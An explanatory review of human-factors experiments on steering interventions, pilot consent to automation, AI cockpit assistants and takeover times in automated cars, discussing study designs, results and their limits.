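The drivers in the 2007 and 2008 experiments were in effect dealing with a machine that made no errors. Neither Inagaki and Itoh's report nor Itoh's review of the two experiments describes a needless intervention or a danger that the support missed. The comparison therefore leaves out the main argument against hard protection, which is that the machine can intervene when there is no danger. In the previous section's worked example, needless interventions outnumbered real rescues by about a hundred to one. The experiments can't show how drivers respond when the machine blocks a safe lane change, whether they still trust it afterwards, or what they do when it misses a danger.

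Some of Itoh's other work concerns how drivers respond when an alarm stays silent. In an experiment on distracted drivers following a car that braked very hard, there were 10 crashes in 200 trials with no alarm, none with an early alarm, and three with an alarm timed to each driver's usual moment of braking. Itoh argues that the early alarm led some drivers to brake when they heard it rather than when the situation looked dangerous. In an earlier experiment, drivers who did this braked much later when the alarm failed to sound. A test in which the alarm always worked would therefore have favoured the early alarm, even though it left some drivers less prepared for a failure.

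Blocking the steering causes an equivalent problem when the driver has a good reason to swerve. Inagaki (2018), in *機械はヒューマンエラー事故を防止できる* (roughly, "machines can prevent accidents caused by human error"), imagines a petrol tanker that brakes suddenly, too close for the driver behind to stop. The driver steers for the next lane, where a car is approaching, but hard protection keeps the driver on course for the tanker. Inagaki argues that the machine can't determine whether the driver has overlooked the approaching car, has judged it far enough away, or has decided that hitting the tanker would be worse. When a driver in a car park presses the accelerator instead of the brake, however, the machine can reasonably infer that the driver did not mean to. Inagaki accepts hard protection for the pedal error but considers soft protection safer for lane changes, while admitting that some mistaken drivers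 will then crash.

In *Design and Evaluation of Semi-automated Steering Interventions for Avoiding Collisions* (2020), Alzamili, who also publishes as Husam Muslim, divided 48 drivers between soft and hard protection. The soft system raised the steering resistance from 1 to as much as 9.6 newton metres and sounded an alert. The hard system disconnected the steering wheel from the tyres and used three tones to signal when it began to act, when the danger had ended and when it returned control.

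Each driver met two hazards that the system could handle, both involving a car in the blind spot, and two that it could not. In one of the second pair, a car approached at 100 km/h and the sensors did not detect it. In the other, the system correctly stopped the driver from hitting a motorcycle in the next lane, but then the vehicle ahead stopped suddenly. Braking alone was almost never enough, so the driver had to steer. The drivers did not know about these limits.

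| Crashes | Soft protection | Hard protection |
|---|---|---|
| Side collision, hazard within the system's limits | 6/48 | 0/48 |
| Rear-end collision, hazard within the limits | 1/48 | 3/48 |
| Side collision, hazard beyond the limits | 23/48 | 20/48 |
| Rear-end collision, hazard beyond the limits | 9/48 | 20/48 |

Within its limits, hard protection performed as the 2012 and 2014 studies would suggest. Beyond them, drivers using it had more than twice as many rear-end collisions, and over the whole experiment they had slightly more crashes, 43 in 96 events against 39. Drivers preferred hard protection for hazards it could handle and soft protection for hazards it couldn't. This supports the idea that people judge a blocking system largely by whether it has just helped them, which would also explain much of the earlier disagreement.

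Hard protection led to four fewer crashes per 48 events within the system's limits and eight more per 48 beyond them. If every crash is equally bad, it is the better design as long as fewer than roughly a third of dangerous events fall outside those limits. That share is probably much lower on real roads than the half in Alzamili's experiment, but the crash counts are small and the stopping-car scenario was built to need steering. The experiment also leaves out false alarms. The system failed by missing a hazard or detecting only part of the situation, never by blocking a driver because of a car that wasn't there.

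Drivers also braked later with hard protection than with soft in both kinds of event. Alzamili suggests that losing any direct link between the wheel and the car's path distracted them. If so, blocking the steering also makes drivers worse at braking, the only control they still have.

### Blocking only where the driver cannot see

In *Design and Evaluation of Adaptive Collision Avoidance Systems*, Muslim and Itoh tried to combine the two designs. Their adaptive system resists the driver when the other car is visible, with more force the harder that car is to judge, and takes over the steering only when the car is wholly in the blind spot. They tested 40 drivers in four groups of ten, which had the adaptive system, soft protection, hard protection or no support. Each driver met four hazards, all of which the systems could detect. In 40 events per group, there were 27 crashes without support,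 10 with soft protection, five with the adaptive system and none with hard protection.

Hard protection was the safest, but the drivers trusted the adaptive system significantly more. The adaptive system's rule is also easier to defend. The driver keeps the override when the other car is visible, because the driver may have information the machine lacks. When the car is hidden, the driver has less basis for disagreeing. The tanker is still a problem, because a driver may need to swerve whether or not the next lane is visible.

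*Long-Term Evaluation of Drivers' Behavioral Adaptation to an Adaptive Collision Avoidance System* (Muslim and Itoh, 2021) tested a version of the adaptive system with 42 drivers in four weekly sessions. They drove without the system in the first session, then with it after reading a two-page manual, after half an hour with an illustrated manual, and after half an hour of practical training. Crashes fell from 77 in 168 hazardous manoeuvres to 26, then 8, then none. The study had no comparison group that skipped the training, so it can't separate the effect of training from that of meeting the same hazards again.

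The ratings may matter more for consent. Drivers understood the system poorly after reading the short manual, and they turned the wheel further during its interventions than they had when driving alone. An owner who agrees to a feature after reading a few pages of a manual is in roughly the same position. Understanding was highest in the fourth session, but trust and acceptance were slightly lower than in the third. Muslim and Itoh interpret this as drivers reaching a more appropriate level of trust. It also means that explaining a system well won't necessarily make people more willing to use it.

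### Steering forces in ordinary driving

Soft protection resists the driver only in an emergency. Other systems apply torque to the wheel all the time, which can conflict with the driver's steering on any bend or lane change. A system built to hold the middle of the lane will pull against a driver who wants to leave it. Yan, Yang and colleagues (2020) describe lane changing as a weakness of existing steering guidance. They propose guidance that uses a deep-learning model of when drivers decide to change lanes to detect that intention, and then assists with the manoeuvre.

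Inferring which lane the driver wants could reduce conflict without asking the driver anything. But if the inference is wrong, the wheel pulls towards a lane the driver never meant to enter, which seems worse than resisting a lane change the driver wants. The force on the wheel needs to be light enough for the driver to correct either mistake.

Drivers also adapt to constant assistance. In a simulator, people with continuous steering guidance kept to their lane better but drove faster, which offset some of the safety benefit. Guidance that acts only when the car is heading outside a set margin can avoid this. A short test at a fixed speed would not reveal this effect, and drivers in several of the Tsukuba experiments were told to hold 80 km/h.

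Newer studies have done more to improve how shared control feels than to test what happens when the human and the machine disagree. The drivers in the 2025 racing experiment by Oh and colleagues had no override, and Uzun and Yildiz's 2026 tests of faulty assistance used a pilot model instead of a human pilot. A pilot model does not get alarmed, wrench at the controls or lose trust in the machine after one bad experience, and those reactions largely determine whether an override works.

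### What simulators leave out

In Muslim and Itoh's month-long simulator experiment, participants could not see or feel crashes and drove on as if nothing had happened, because the researchers did not want one accident to affect the next drive. This was a sensible way to collect data, but participants rated their trust in the system without knowing every time it had failed them. Since a simulator crash doesn't hurt, the experiment also leaves open how a frightened driver would respond to a stiff steering wheel. Some might overpower it without noticing the extra force, and others might let go.

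In the later Tsukuba simulator experiments, drivers could not see into the blind spot even by turning their heads. On a road, drivers can look over their shoulders, so these experiments probably exaggerate both the number of crashes without support and the benefit of blocking.

The hardest thing to reproduce in a simulator is how often drivers meet hazards. Each of Alzamili's drivers made 24 lane changes, four of them dangerous. People who meet a hazard every few minutes expect the next one and have good reason to believe an alarm, so their responses are weak evidence of how drivers used to false alarms would respond.

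Few participants in experiments of this size would encounter a rare error. If a system wrongly blocked 1% of safe lane changes, only about one participant in five would experience the fault over 20 safe lane changes each. The other four would rate a system that had never wrongly stopped them. An owner making thousands of lane changes would encounter the fault repeatedly and, unlike a participant, could switch the system off.

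## Surveys and experiments on asking pilots for consent

None of the driving experiments tested a machine that asked before acting, because there is no time to ask when a car is about to hit something. Airline pilots often have seconds or minutes to consider a new route or a diversion to another airport, so researchers can study management by consent by watching pilots accept or reject such proposals.

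### What pilots say they want

Wesley Olson and Nadine Sarter asked 206 airline pilots about management by consent, management by exception and full automation. The pilots strongly preferred management by consent, and the reason they gave most often was control. They were more willing to let the machine start an action by itself when time was short, when they were busy, or when the task was not very critical.

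The pilots' criteria make sense for routine work, since a busy pilot doesn't want to approve every small adjustment. They are less helpful in emergencies because they conflict. The lack of time and the pilot's workload favour management by exception, but the task is as critical as any the pilot will face, which favours management by consent.

Of the pilots surveyed, 78.2% had at some point been surprised by the automation. Many also said overriding it was too easy, too difficult, or both. Both complaints can be true of the same cockpit if a pilot can disconnect one function by accident but can't work out how to stop another. Olson (2001), in *Identifying and Mitigating the Risks of Cockpit Automation*, cites earlier work with Sarter in which more than 75% of the override problems pilots reported came from reprogramming the automation, and far fewer from taking manual control. Pilots may therefore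 find it easier to fly the aircraft by hand than to get the automation to do something different.

These surprises cast some doubt on the pilots' reason for wanting consent. A pilot who approves an action without knowing what it will do has little control over the result. A survey can't measure how often that happens, because pilots can't report mistakes they didn't notice.

### Eight descents, each with something wrong

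In *Management by consent in human-machine systems*, Olson and Sarter (2001) tested whether pilots could make informed decisions about the machine's proposals. Thirty Boeing 757 pilots each flew eight simulated descents while responding to clearances, which are instructions from air traffic controllers. Each descent contained a different conflict, and a pilot who noticed it could refuse the proposed action or step in.

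The experiment concerned the future use of data link, a system that sends clearances to the cockpit as digital messages instead of by voice. *Informed consent in distributed cognitive systems*, an earlier conference paper (Olson and Sarter, 1999), describes the design. The researchers varied the time pressure, the type of conflict, and whether the display showed the clearance as text or graphics. They also varied data link gating, the arrangement for passing a clearance to the aircraft's computers.

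Some of the conflicts were in the clearance itself. It might break another restriction on the flight or make no sense given the aircraft's current state, as when it called for a descent to an altitude above the aircraft. In other cases the clearance was fine, but the automation did less or more than the pilot expected, or did the task in an undesirable way.

Pilots often missed the conflicts, especially under time pressure, and so let the automation proceed. They did worse when the clearance was fine but the automation mishandled it, and worst when the automation did more than they expected. Olson reports that nearly 25% of the pilots who opened the computer page showing evidence of an error still missed it, because the page was cluttered with similar-looking numbers.

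When a pilot approves one change, the automation can make others that the pilot didn't agree to. Suppose air traffic control moves a 757 to a parallel runway. When the pilot enters the new runway, the flight management computer deletes every altitude restriction stored for the descent. Its designers assumed that a new runway usually means landing in the opposite direction, which would make the old restrictions useless. With a parallel runway, the restrictions still apply and the controller expects the aircraft to meet them, but the pilot has no reason to check whether they have been deleted.

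Olson and Sarter attribute the missed conflicts to weak feedback from the automation and to pilots' difficulty in predicting what it would do. Pilots of highly automated aircraft tend to check only the readings that should change if the system is doing what they expect, rather than scanning all their instruments. This works well for confirming expected actions, but it gives pilots no reason to look for extra ones.

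The problem was worse when the system loaded clearances into the aircraft's computers automatically. Pilots then knew less about the aircraft's current state and were less likely to notice a "descent" to an altitude above them. When the aircraft climbed, some pilots responded late or started troubleshooting an autopilot they presumed was faulty. Typing in an altitude by hand is tedious, but it probably makes a pilot look at the number and compare it with the altimeter.

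Olson's 1999 dissertation, *Supporting Coordination in Widely Distributed Cognitive Systems*, evidently describes the same experiment. Olson adds that pilots detected fewer conflicts if they had high trust in air traffic control or low trust in the automation. The first result makes sense because a pilot who trusts the controller has less reason to question a clearance. The second is odd because distrust should make people check more carefully. Perhaps pilots who distrust the automation use it less and so know less about how it behaves, but that is a guess.

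Pilots with between 600 and 1,500 hours on their current aircraft were less likely to detect the faulty behaviour than those with fewer or more hours. Olson suggests that they had forgotten some of their initial training and had not yet gained enough experience in service to make up for it.

The conflicts, like the hazards in the driving simulators, came far more often than they would in ordinary service, so the experiment may well understate how often pilots would miss a rare one. The displays date from the 1990s, and better ones could reduce the misses, but pilots would still need to know what to look for.

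### What informed approval requires

A pilot's approval means little unless the pilot notices the proposal and the relevant information, and understands what the machine will do, including side effects such as the deleted altitudes. The pilot also needs enough time to refuse and a way to refuse that they can use under pressure.

Some pilots fail at each step. Suppose 80% of pilots open the right page, three-quarters of those spot the error, as in Olson's example, and 90% of those have time to refuse. Only 54% of the faulty proposals get stopped, even though most pilots succeed at each step. The 80% and the 90% are invented, but multiplying the rates shows why a confirm button protects less than it seems to.

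Understanding is probably the hardest part of consent to ensure. Olson describes a study of a flight-planning aid that did not account for where hazardous weather was heading. Pilots often followed its risky suggestions, though they had full authority to reject them. Olson still counts this as a limit on their authority, because the aid's reasoning was too complex for them to judge whether a suggestion was sound.

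Asking a second pilot to confirm the decision is of limited help. Olson cites research in which the second crew member caught relatively few errors, because both pilots understood the flight and the automation in much the same way. An air traffic controller or airline dispatcher, who sees different information, may be a better check when there is time to call one.

### The difficulty of stepping in

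If pilots are poor at checking proposals, one alternative is management by exception, in which the other party acts unless the supervisor steps in. *To Intervene or not to Intervene* (Dekker and Woods, 1999) examined what this would require of air traffic controllers. Under the "free flight" proposals of the time, aircraft would choose their own routes, and controllers would intervene only in exceptional situations. The controllers would mostly be supervising flight crews rather than a computer, but the supervisor's problem is much the same in both cases.

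Dekker and Woods gathered four controllers, a pilot and a flight dispatcher around a mock radar picture and gave them the rules of the future system. In the incident they describe most fully, two streams of traffic were crossing when one aircraft lost its radio just after reporting that it had started a climb. Its altitude reporting had also failed, and nobody knew how high it was or where it would go.

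One controller wanted to take control of all the incoming aircraft at once and keep them five miles apart. Others objected that this would be chaotic and might use twice the space needed. The group considered making every crew announce its manoeuvres in advance, but that would overload the controller with messages. Taking control of only the leading aircraft would leave controlled and uncontrolled traffic mixed, perhaps on a collision course. A general warning would help little because nobody could predict what the silent aircraft would do. One controller finally asked whether they had to do anything, since they didn't have all the parameters.

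Dekker and Woods call the controllers' position a double bind. Like the computer in Inagaki and Sheridan's model, the controller gains evidence by waiting but loses time. A controller who steps in early has to restrict many aircraft with little evidence, because nobody yet knows which ones the trouble will affect. Waiting leaves fewer aircraft to deal with, but the controller then has to take detailed control of them as the situation worsens.

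Their distinction between an anomaly and an exception explains why the evidence takes so long to arrive. An anomaly is something wrong in the process, such as a failed radio. An exception, as they use the word, is a judgement that whoever is handling the problem is not coping, or soon won't be. A pilot watching an automatic manoeuvre has to make the same judgement. A bumpy ride or a strange heading may mean either that the machine is failing or that it is dealing with a real danger.

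An alarm that sounds when a measurement crosses a threshold doesn't solve this, because any threshold will trigger it too early or too late in many cases. Dekker and Woods propose that the machine continuously report how hard it is working to keep things on target, so that the person can investigate before it reaches its limits. They doubt that experience alone would fix the timing. After a close call, controllers tend to step in earlier, but then they can't tell whether stepping in was necessary, and they may go back to waiting.

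The study had six people discuss a static picture, so it can't show how often controllers would get the timing wrong. Its result is persuasive mainly because the participants had no time limit and still didn't agree on when or how to step in. A pilot with a ten-second countdown has to make the same decision with hardly any time.

### Comparing consent and exception

Both arrangements require a pilot to spot a bad proposal in order to reject or veto it. They differ only when the pilot doesn't respond to a proposal.

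A short calculation, which does not come from any of these studies, makes the comparison more exact. Let $b$ be the share of the machine's proposals that are bad, and $s$ the share that the pilot doesn't answer in time, whether good or bad. Assume that pilots check equally well under both arrangements when they do answer. Consent then blocks all the unanswered proposals, and exception carries them all out. If $H$ is the harm done by a bad proposal and $G$ the benefit of a good one, consent is the better arrangement when

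$$s\,b\,H > s\,(1-b)\,G \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad \frac{H}{G} > \frac{1-b}{b}$$

If 2% of proposals are bad, their total harm exceeds the total benefit of the good ones only when a bad proposal does more than 49 times as much harm as a good one does good. That ratio is plausible for a route change that saves a little fuel but could put the aircraft near high ground if wrong. When the aircraft will crash unless somebody acts, the ratio is implausible because the benefit of a good proposal is enormous.

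This fits the pilots' willingness to accept exception for uncritical tasks, where $H$ is small, but it doesn't explain why workload changed their preference. A busy pilot leaves more proposals unanswered, which raises $s$, but $s$ cancels from both sides. Workload therefore makes the choice matter more without favouring either arrangement. The pilots may have been considering the effort of answering, which the calculation leaves out.

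The assumption that pilots check proposals equally carefully under management by consent and management by exception is doubtful. Having to press a button might make a pilot look harder at the proposal. It might also become a habit, in which case the two would differ only in the extra button press.

In *Effect of Pilot and Air Traffic Control Experiences and Automation Management Strategies*, Liu, Reynolds and colleagues (2011) had pilots, air traffic controllers and people with neither background operate a simulated uncrewed aircraft under management by consent or management by exception. They found no significant difference in performance, workload or situation awareness between the two arrangements, between the groups, or in how the groups responded to the arrangements.

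The calculation would predict this result if the operators answered nearly every proposal, since $s$ would be close to zero. The result is some evidence against the idea that asking for approval is enough to keep people well informed. If it were enough, the operators who had to approve each action should have known more about what was going on. The result doesn't establish that the choice is unimportant.

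### Recommendations from cockpit assistants

Recent experiments give pilots a computer assistant that suggests what to do. The most informative is *Beyond Recommendations* (2024), in which Zhang, Feger and colleagues studied diversions, or decisions to land somewhere other than the planned destination. They divided 32 professional pilots into four groups of eight. All the groups could consult a table of nearby airports during an emergency. For one group, the assistant also recommended up to three airports. A second group got no recommendations but could use the table throughout the flight, with possible problems highlighted in yellow and red. A third group had both kinds of help, and the fourth had only the plain table.

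In the scenario that tested the pilots' judgement, a power cut closed Hamburg airport about an hour before landing. The assistant's first choice was Hanover, the usual alternative. It did not account for traffic, though most other flights bound for Hamburg would also divert to Hanover and fill the airport. The researchers had told the pilots beforehand that the assistant considered only what was in the table.

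| Help from the assistant | Chose Hanover without considering traffic |
|---|---|
| Plain table | 1 of 8 |
| Recommendations | 6 of 8 |
| Continuous highlights | 4 of 8 |
| Highlights and recommendations | 3 of 8 |

Only the difference between recommendations and the plain table was statistically significant, and with eight pilots in a group, its size is very uncertain. Still, these were professionals with no time pressure in this scenario and an explicit description of what the assistant ignored, and six of them made a decision that overlooked the same thing. Three pilots in that group set the recommendations aside and worked out their own options, and two of them considered the traffic.

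Recommendations alone didn't reliably save time either. After an engine failure, pilots in all three AI groups decided about 85 to 119 seconds faster on average than those with the plain table. When a passenger had a heart attack over the sea, pilots with recommendations alone were no faster than those with the plain table. Those who also had the continuous highlights were 82 seconds faster, but the difference was only marginally significant.

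Zhang and colleagues attribute the speed to preparation. Pilots who had followed the table during normal flight often had a plan before the emergency and could use the recommendation to confirm it. Those who first saw the table during the emergency had to start from the recommendation and work backwards to check it. Olson and Sarter found that pilots are bad at checking a proposal when they have no expectations to compare it with. Continuous information lets pilots form those expectations before the proposal arrives.

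The highlights also biased some pilots. The assistant marked slightly wet runways at Berlin in red, and these pilots leaned towards Hanover even though they considered the wetness harmless.

Seventeen pilots welcomed or asked for recommendations from the assistant, while eleven rejected them or found them unhelpful. Seventeen pilots also wanted to know exactly what the assistant took into account, such as whether its fuel figure included the final reserve. Some suggested that it should show its recommendation only after the pilot had decided. One compared this with good practice between crew members, since a first officer will probably just agree if the captain names a preferred airport first.

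*Augmenting Human Cognition With Generative AI* (Zhang and Reicherts, 2025) reviews this and related work. People relied too heavily on recommendations in difficult decisions, and increasingly so as they kept using the system, even when the sessions were short and spread out. In interviews, pilots said they would not trust an AI blindly, but they also rejected having to review every recommendation, which management by consent depends on.

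Zhang and Reicherts propose that people reason for themselves first, then use the machine to improve their reasoning. In an investment task, participants who wrote down a plan and then received comments on it from a language model built slightly better diversified portfolios, with fewer trades, than participants who received recommendations. Preferences were evenly split between the two approaches. Pilots could hardly write out a plan during an engine fire, but they already keep a fallback airport in mind during normal flight, and an assistant could ask them for it then.

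### Language models and digital co-pilots

Assistants built on large language models, the technology behind chatbots, can propose a much wider range of actions. *LeRAAT* (2025) connects one to a flight simulator. In an initial evaluation with professional pilots, the assistant gave advice and the pilots kept authority. How well consent works with such an assistant depends on how often its advice is wrong, and in what way.

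*AeroCopilotBench* (2026) tests whether language-model agents in a simulated cockpit follow the emergency procedures in each aircraft's handbook. Over repeated runs, the agents skipped steps and departed from the correct procedure where general aviation knowledge didn't match the particular aircraft's requirements. When an agent skips a step, the machine does less than the pilot expects, which Olson and Sarter's pilots noticed more often than a machine doing more. A procedure that is right for most aircraft but wrong for this one may be harder to catch, because an experienced pilot would expect it.

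Other trials tested assistants with larger groups of pilots. In the autumn of 2025, 21 commercial pilots at DLR, the German Aerospace Center, flew three simulated situations with and without an assistant called AIR-DA, which helps with air traffic control instructions, decisions in cruise and preparations for landing. DLR (2025) recorded the pilots' gaze, decisions, workload and trust in the system, and was still evaluating the data that November. FlightGlobal reports a similar comparison, with results also pending, in which 24 students of the US Air Force's test pilot school flew a Learjet 25 with and without an AI co-pilot.

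Neither DLR's account nor CORDIS's *Testing a new digital assistant for pilots*, from the European Commission's research service, mentions planting errors in the assistant's advice. Without planted errors, a trial can show that an assistant reduces workload but provides little evidence of whether pilots would refuse a bad proposal. This matters more because DLR is considering such assistants for airliners flown by one pilot for part or all of the flight. That pilot would have nobody else in the cockpit to catch errors, although a second pilot may catch relatively few.

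One European project has tested a digital co-pilot that suggests some actions to the pilot and takes others itself. DLR's *Flight Trials with AI-Based Digital Co-Pilot Successfully Conducted* (2025) describes four flights with four test pilots in a light aircraft in Italy. In a scenario with an ill passenger, the system could suggest a diversion. When the pilot acted drowsy, it gave several levels of alert and moved tasks from the pilot to the machine. When the pilot pretended to be incapacitated, it started an emergency automatic landing.

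An alert pilot can reject the diversion the system suggests, but if the system judges the pilot incapacitated, it doesn't wait for an answer. A healthy pilot could therefore lose the chance to refuse if the system misjudged their condition. Four flights with pilots acting out symptoms aren't enough to estimate how often that would happen.

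## Experiments on handing control back to a driver

An automated car can also make the opposite mistake and give control to a driver who isn't ready for it. When the system reaches a limit, such as roadworks or missing lane markings, it has to return control to someone who may have been watching a film. Asking for consent doesn't remove the risk, because a driver can press a button or grab the wheel within two seconds without knowing why the car is returning control or what is in the next lane. Like many of Olson and Sarter's pilots, that driver has agreed to something without knowing what it involves.

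How much the driver should already know depends on the type of automation. SAE International, an engineering standards body, uses a different scale from Sheridan and Verplank's. At SAE Level 2, the driver must watch the road throughout. At Level 3, the driver may do something else but must take over on request. A Level 4 car needs no driver in the conditions it was designed for, so its driver might sleep.

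### From the alert to stable control

A takeover starts when the driver notices the alert, which may be a sound, a light or a vibration. The driver then looks up, puts down whatever they are holding, and moves their hands to the wheel and their feet to the pedals. They must also work out what the traffic is doing, choose whether to brake, steer or carry on, and act without destabilising the car. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) describes much the same stages and cites evidence that moving the arms back to the wheel takes longer than noticing and processing the alert.

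The stages overlap, and drivers can complete the physical ones before their attention has recovered. Drivers with five to seven seconds' warning typically look at the road in under a second and touch the wheel in under two. On real roads, they can take at least 15 seconds to return to watching the road ahead as much as they do in ordinary manual driving.

The first touch of the wheel is a poor sign that the driver is in control. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, reviewed 100 articles and distinguished physical readiness from the first conscious steering or braking. They note that the time drivers take to become physically ready hardly changes between traffic situations, perhaps because the response is largely a reflex. If becoming ready included understanding the road, it should take longer in a complicated scene. *Multidimensional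 Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2025) reports a similar split. Drivers who were more aware of the situation looked up and pressed the mode switch sooner, but their awareness added little to explaining when they began consciously controlling the car.

A driver can act consciously and still control the car poorly. In a meta-analysis of 51 studies, Sekadakis and Yannis found that shorter takeover times were associated with harsher acceleration and more wandering within the lane. Urgency probably explains part of this, since drivers in an emergency take over faster and handle the car more roughly.

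The UK Department for Transport's *Regaining Situational Awareness as a User in Charge* (2025) describes drivers who had control before they were ready. In simulators at University College London (UCL) and Loughborough University, 97 people each took eight automated motorway trips. On most trips they read, ate, drank, did a puzzle, played Tetris or watched a film until the car requested a takeover. They had 30 seconds to take over and were told to do so when they felt ready and safe.

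At UCL, drivers regained control by steering or pressing a pedal. Only 12.1% of the Tetris players had completely stopped playing and put the phone away when they began driving. Some participants drove while still eating or holding a pen. They rarely checked their mirrors, and 16.6% of the UCL participants never reached the speed that the traffic or roadworks required. All of these would have counted as prompt takeovers if judged only by the first steering or pedal input.

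### Five seconds or seven

*“Take over!”* (Gold, Damböck and colleagues, 2013) describes one of the best-known early experiments. Thirty-two BMW employees rode in a simulated car at up to 120 km/h while doing a visual search task on a screen. The researchers told them the system was flawless and needed no monitoring unless it requested a takeover. The car in front then swerved to reveal an accident blocking the lane, and the takeover alarm sounded either five or seven seconds before the car would have hit it. A separate group faced the same accident while driving manually, with no alarm.

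| | 5 seconds' warning | 7 seconds' warning |
|---|---|---|
| First deliberate braking | 2.06 s | 3.10 s |
| First deliberate steering | 2.27 s | 3.65 s |
| Average peak acceleration, after automation | 6.81 m/s² | 5.67 m/s² |
| Average peak acceleration, manual driving | 2.89 m/s² | 1.78 m/s² |

Drivers given seven seconds instead of five started braking about one second later, so they used roughly half the extra time to decide and half for the manoeuvre. Even with seven seconds, people returning from automation braked and swerved about twice as hard as manual drivers with five seconds. Only a few drivers looked over their shoulder before changing lanes, and a car in the blind spot could have caused a collision in either group.

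The comparison with manual driving is more convincing than the one between the five- and seven-second warnings. The difference in acceleration between the two warning groups was not statistically significant, and the analysis included only 28 drivers using automation and 13 driving manually. The study supports the view that seven seconds is short for a distracted driver, but it doesn't show how many seconds would be enough.

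### Drivers in no hurry

Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles*, objected that researchers had concentrated on emergencies, whereas a driver leaving a motorway has plenty of notice. Twenty-six people in a simulator monitored the system or read a newspaper, then resumed control when prompted, with no time pressure. According to Eureka Magazine's *Takeover time in driverless cars crucial to safety*, they took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to do so. They were slower, and their times varied more, when they had been reading.

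A driver who takes 25 seconds to take over when nothing is urgent may be able to do it in five. In their meta-analysis, Zhang and colleagues distinguish the ability to take over quickly from the motivation to do so. They gathered 520 average takeover times from 129 studies with 4,556 participants. The overall mean was 2.72 seconds, but the averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with the longest from an experiment that used a 60-second countdown.

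Their comparisons within studies give a better idea of what slows people down:

| Condition | Change in mean takeover time |
|---|---|
| Visual alert only, compared with a sound | +1.41 s |
| More time available | +1.35 s |
| Holding a device | +1.33 s |
| Eyes closed beforehand | +1.19 s |
| No takeover request | +0.58 s |
| Other traffic | +0.49 s |
| Visual task without a handheld device | +0.29 s |
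| Second takeover, compared with the first | −1.00 s |

The figures for visual alerts, closed eyes and traffic each come from five or fewer studies. Zhang and colleagues found no consistent effect of age, possibly because older drivers compensate by taking over promptly even when they don't have to.

The effect of practice matters most when applying these results. In 92 of the 129 studies, the same people went through several conditions, so many of the recorded times came from drivers who had just practiced. An owner whose car requests a takeover once a month is more like a participant on the first trial.

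### What the averages conceal

Takeover times have a long tail of slow responses that an average does not show. In *Rolling out the red (and green) carpet*, Eriksson, Petermeijer and colleagues repeat the warning that designing for the average driver leaves out a large part of the driving population. In the UK study, average times were mostly between three and five seconds, but individual times ranged from 0.70 to 24.40 seconds. The UCL participants who had been reading a magazine averaged 4.33 seconds, with a standard deviation of 3.39. If their times followed a log-normal curve, a common shape for response times, about 6% would have exceeded the ten seconds that UN rules give drivers using lane-keeping systems.

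The averages can also omit the worst cases. Zhang and colleagues point out that the reported means exclude participants who never responded, so if nine drivers take over in three seconds and a tenth does nothing, the published average is three seconds.

Some researchers directly report how long slower drivers take to respond. *Takeover times in highly automated driving (level3)*, from UDV, the German insurers' accident research body, gives the time within which 90% of drivers responded. That is more useful to a designer than a mean, though it still leaves out the slowest tenth of drivers.

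No experiment of this size can measure the rarest failures. Zhang and colleagues suggest that accidents may come from the slowest one in 100,000 takeovers, beyond the 99.999th percentile of takeover time, for instance because the driver is asleep. The UK study had at most 776 takeovers. Even if all of them had been independent and successful, the study would only have shown with 95% confidence that the failure rate was below about one in 260.

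### Takeovers on real roads

Only five of the 129 studies in the meta-analysis used a real car. Liang and colleagues calculated an average of 1.14 seconds from 1,143 takeovers reported by four vehicle manufacturers, less than half the meta-analysis figure. The manufacturers' drivers were probably testing the cars and expecting trouble, so the difference may not be due to the use of simulators.

*Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (Wang and Zhou, 2026) uses a much larger set of recordings, covering 16,446 takeovers by 364 drivers using Level 2 systems. The drivers often took over without a takeover request. The recordings came from openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system that either controlled the car or logged what the factory system did. Wang and Zhou examined 6,206 takeovers in which the driver stayed in lane or kept following another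 vehicle.

In 65.6% of the takeovers that involved braking or steering, the driver acted before the system disengaged, but typically by less than a tenth of a second. In 2,031 cases the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead when the system disengaged. In 78.5% of these, the time to collision (the gap divided by the closing speed) fell lower in the five seconds after disengagement than in the five seconds before. Wang and Zhou estimate that about a quarter of these conflicts remained unresolved after five seconds.

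Some of this follows from how time to collision works. If $s$ is the gap, $c$ the closing speed and $b$ the car's deceleration relative to the vehicle ahead, then

$$\frac{d\,\text{TTC}}{dt} = -1 + \frac{s\,b}{c^2}$$

Suppose a car is 30 metres behind another and closing at 10 metres per second, so the time to collision is three seconds. If braking reduces the closing speed at a steady 2 m/s², the car avoids a crash with five metres to spare, but the time to collision still drops to about 2.2 seconds before it rises.

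The margin can therefore shrink even when a driver responds competently. The drivers also took over because something was going wrong, and the recordings can't show what the system would have done if they hadn't intervened. The result is still a reason not to treat disengagement as the end of a takeover. These drivers were supposed to be watching the road, and a Level 3 driver who had been watching a film would have more to catch up on.

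### Drowsy and sleeping drivers

Automated driving can itself make people sleepy. *Exploring the Temporal Design of Olfactory-Auditory Takeover Reminders* (2026), a study of reminders that combine smell and sound, used 20 minutes of monotonous automated driving to make participants sleepy. Half the participants slept in a simulator study of a Level 3 system, and Wörle and Metz followed up that study with interviews in *Misuse or abuse of automation?*

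Tomzig, Wörle and colleagues (2025), in *The arousal paradox in critical task performance in automated driving*, asked 24 volunteers to sleep no more than four hours the night before, then had them nap in a reclining simulator seat during automated drives of 20, 40 and 60 minutes. A takeover request ended each nap.

Drivers made more errors after waking from the deeper stages of sleep than when they had already been awake. But the clearest delay in taking over came after the lightest stage, with only a non-significant trend toward delay after the deeper ones. A system that measured readiness by how quickly the driver pressed the button could therefore have handed control to some of the drivers who made the most errors.

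A heart-rate monitor might not reveal drowsiness either, because after deeper sleep the drivers' hearts beat faster while their brain activity still looked drowsy. Tomzig and colleagues attribute the faster heartbeat to the stress of having to act at once. They recommend giving people time between waking and taking over, and note that aviation guidelines advise pilots to wait 15 to 20 minutes after a nap.

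Estimates of how long a driver needs to take back control vary widely. *Resync* (2021) summarises earlier experiments by Johanna Wörle and colleagues in which sleep slowed reactions by about three seconds. Sixty seconds seemed to be enough for a takeover, but drivers given 15 seconds drove significantly worse. In *From Sleep Mode to Drive Mode* (2025), Diederichs, Hermanns and colleagues set no deadline. Over 33 drives, their nine participants took an average of 1.5 minutes, and at most about 3.5 minutes, to switch off the automation after a nap.

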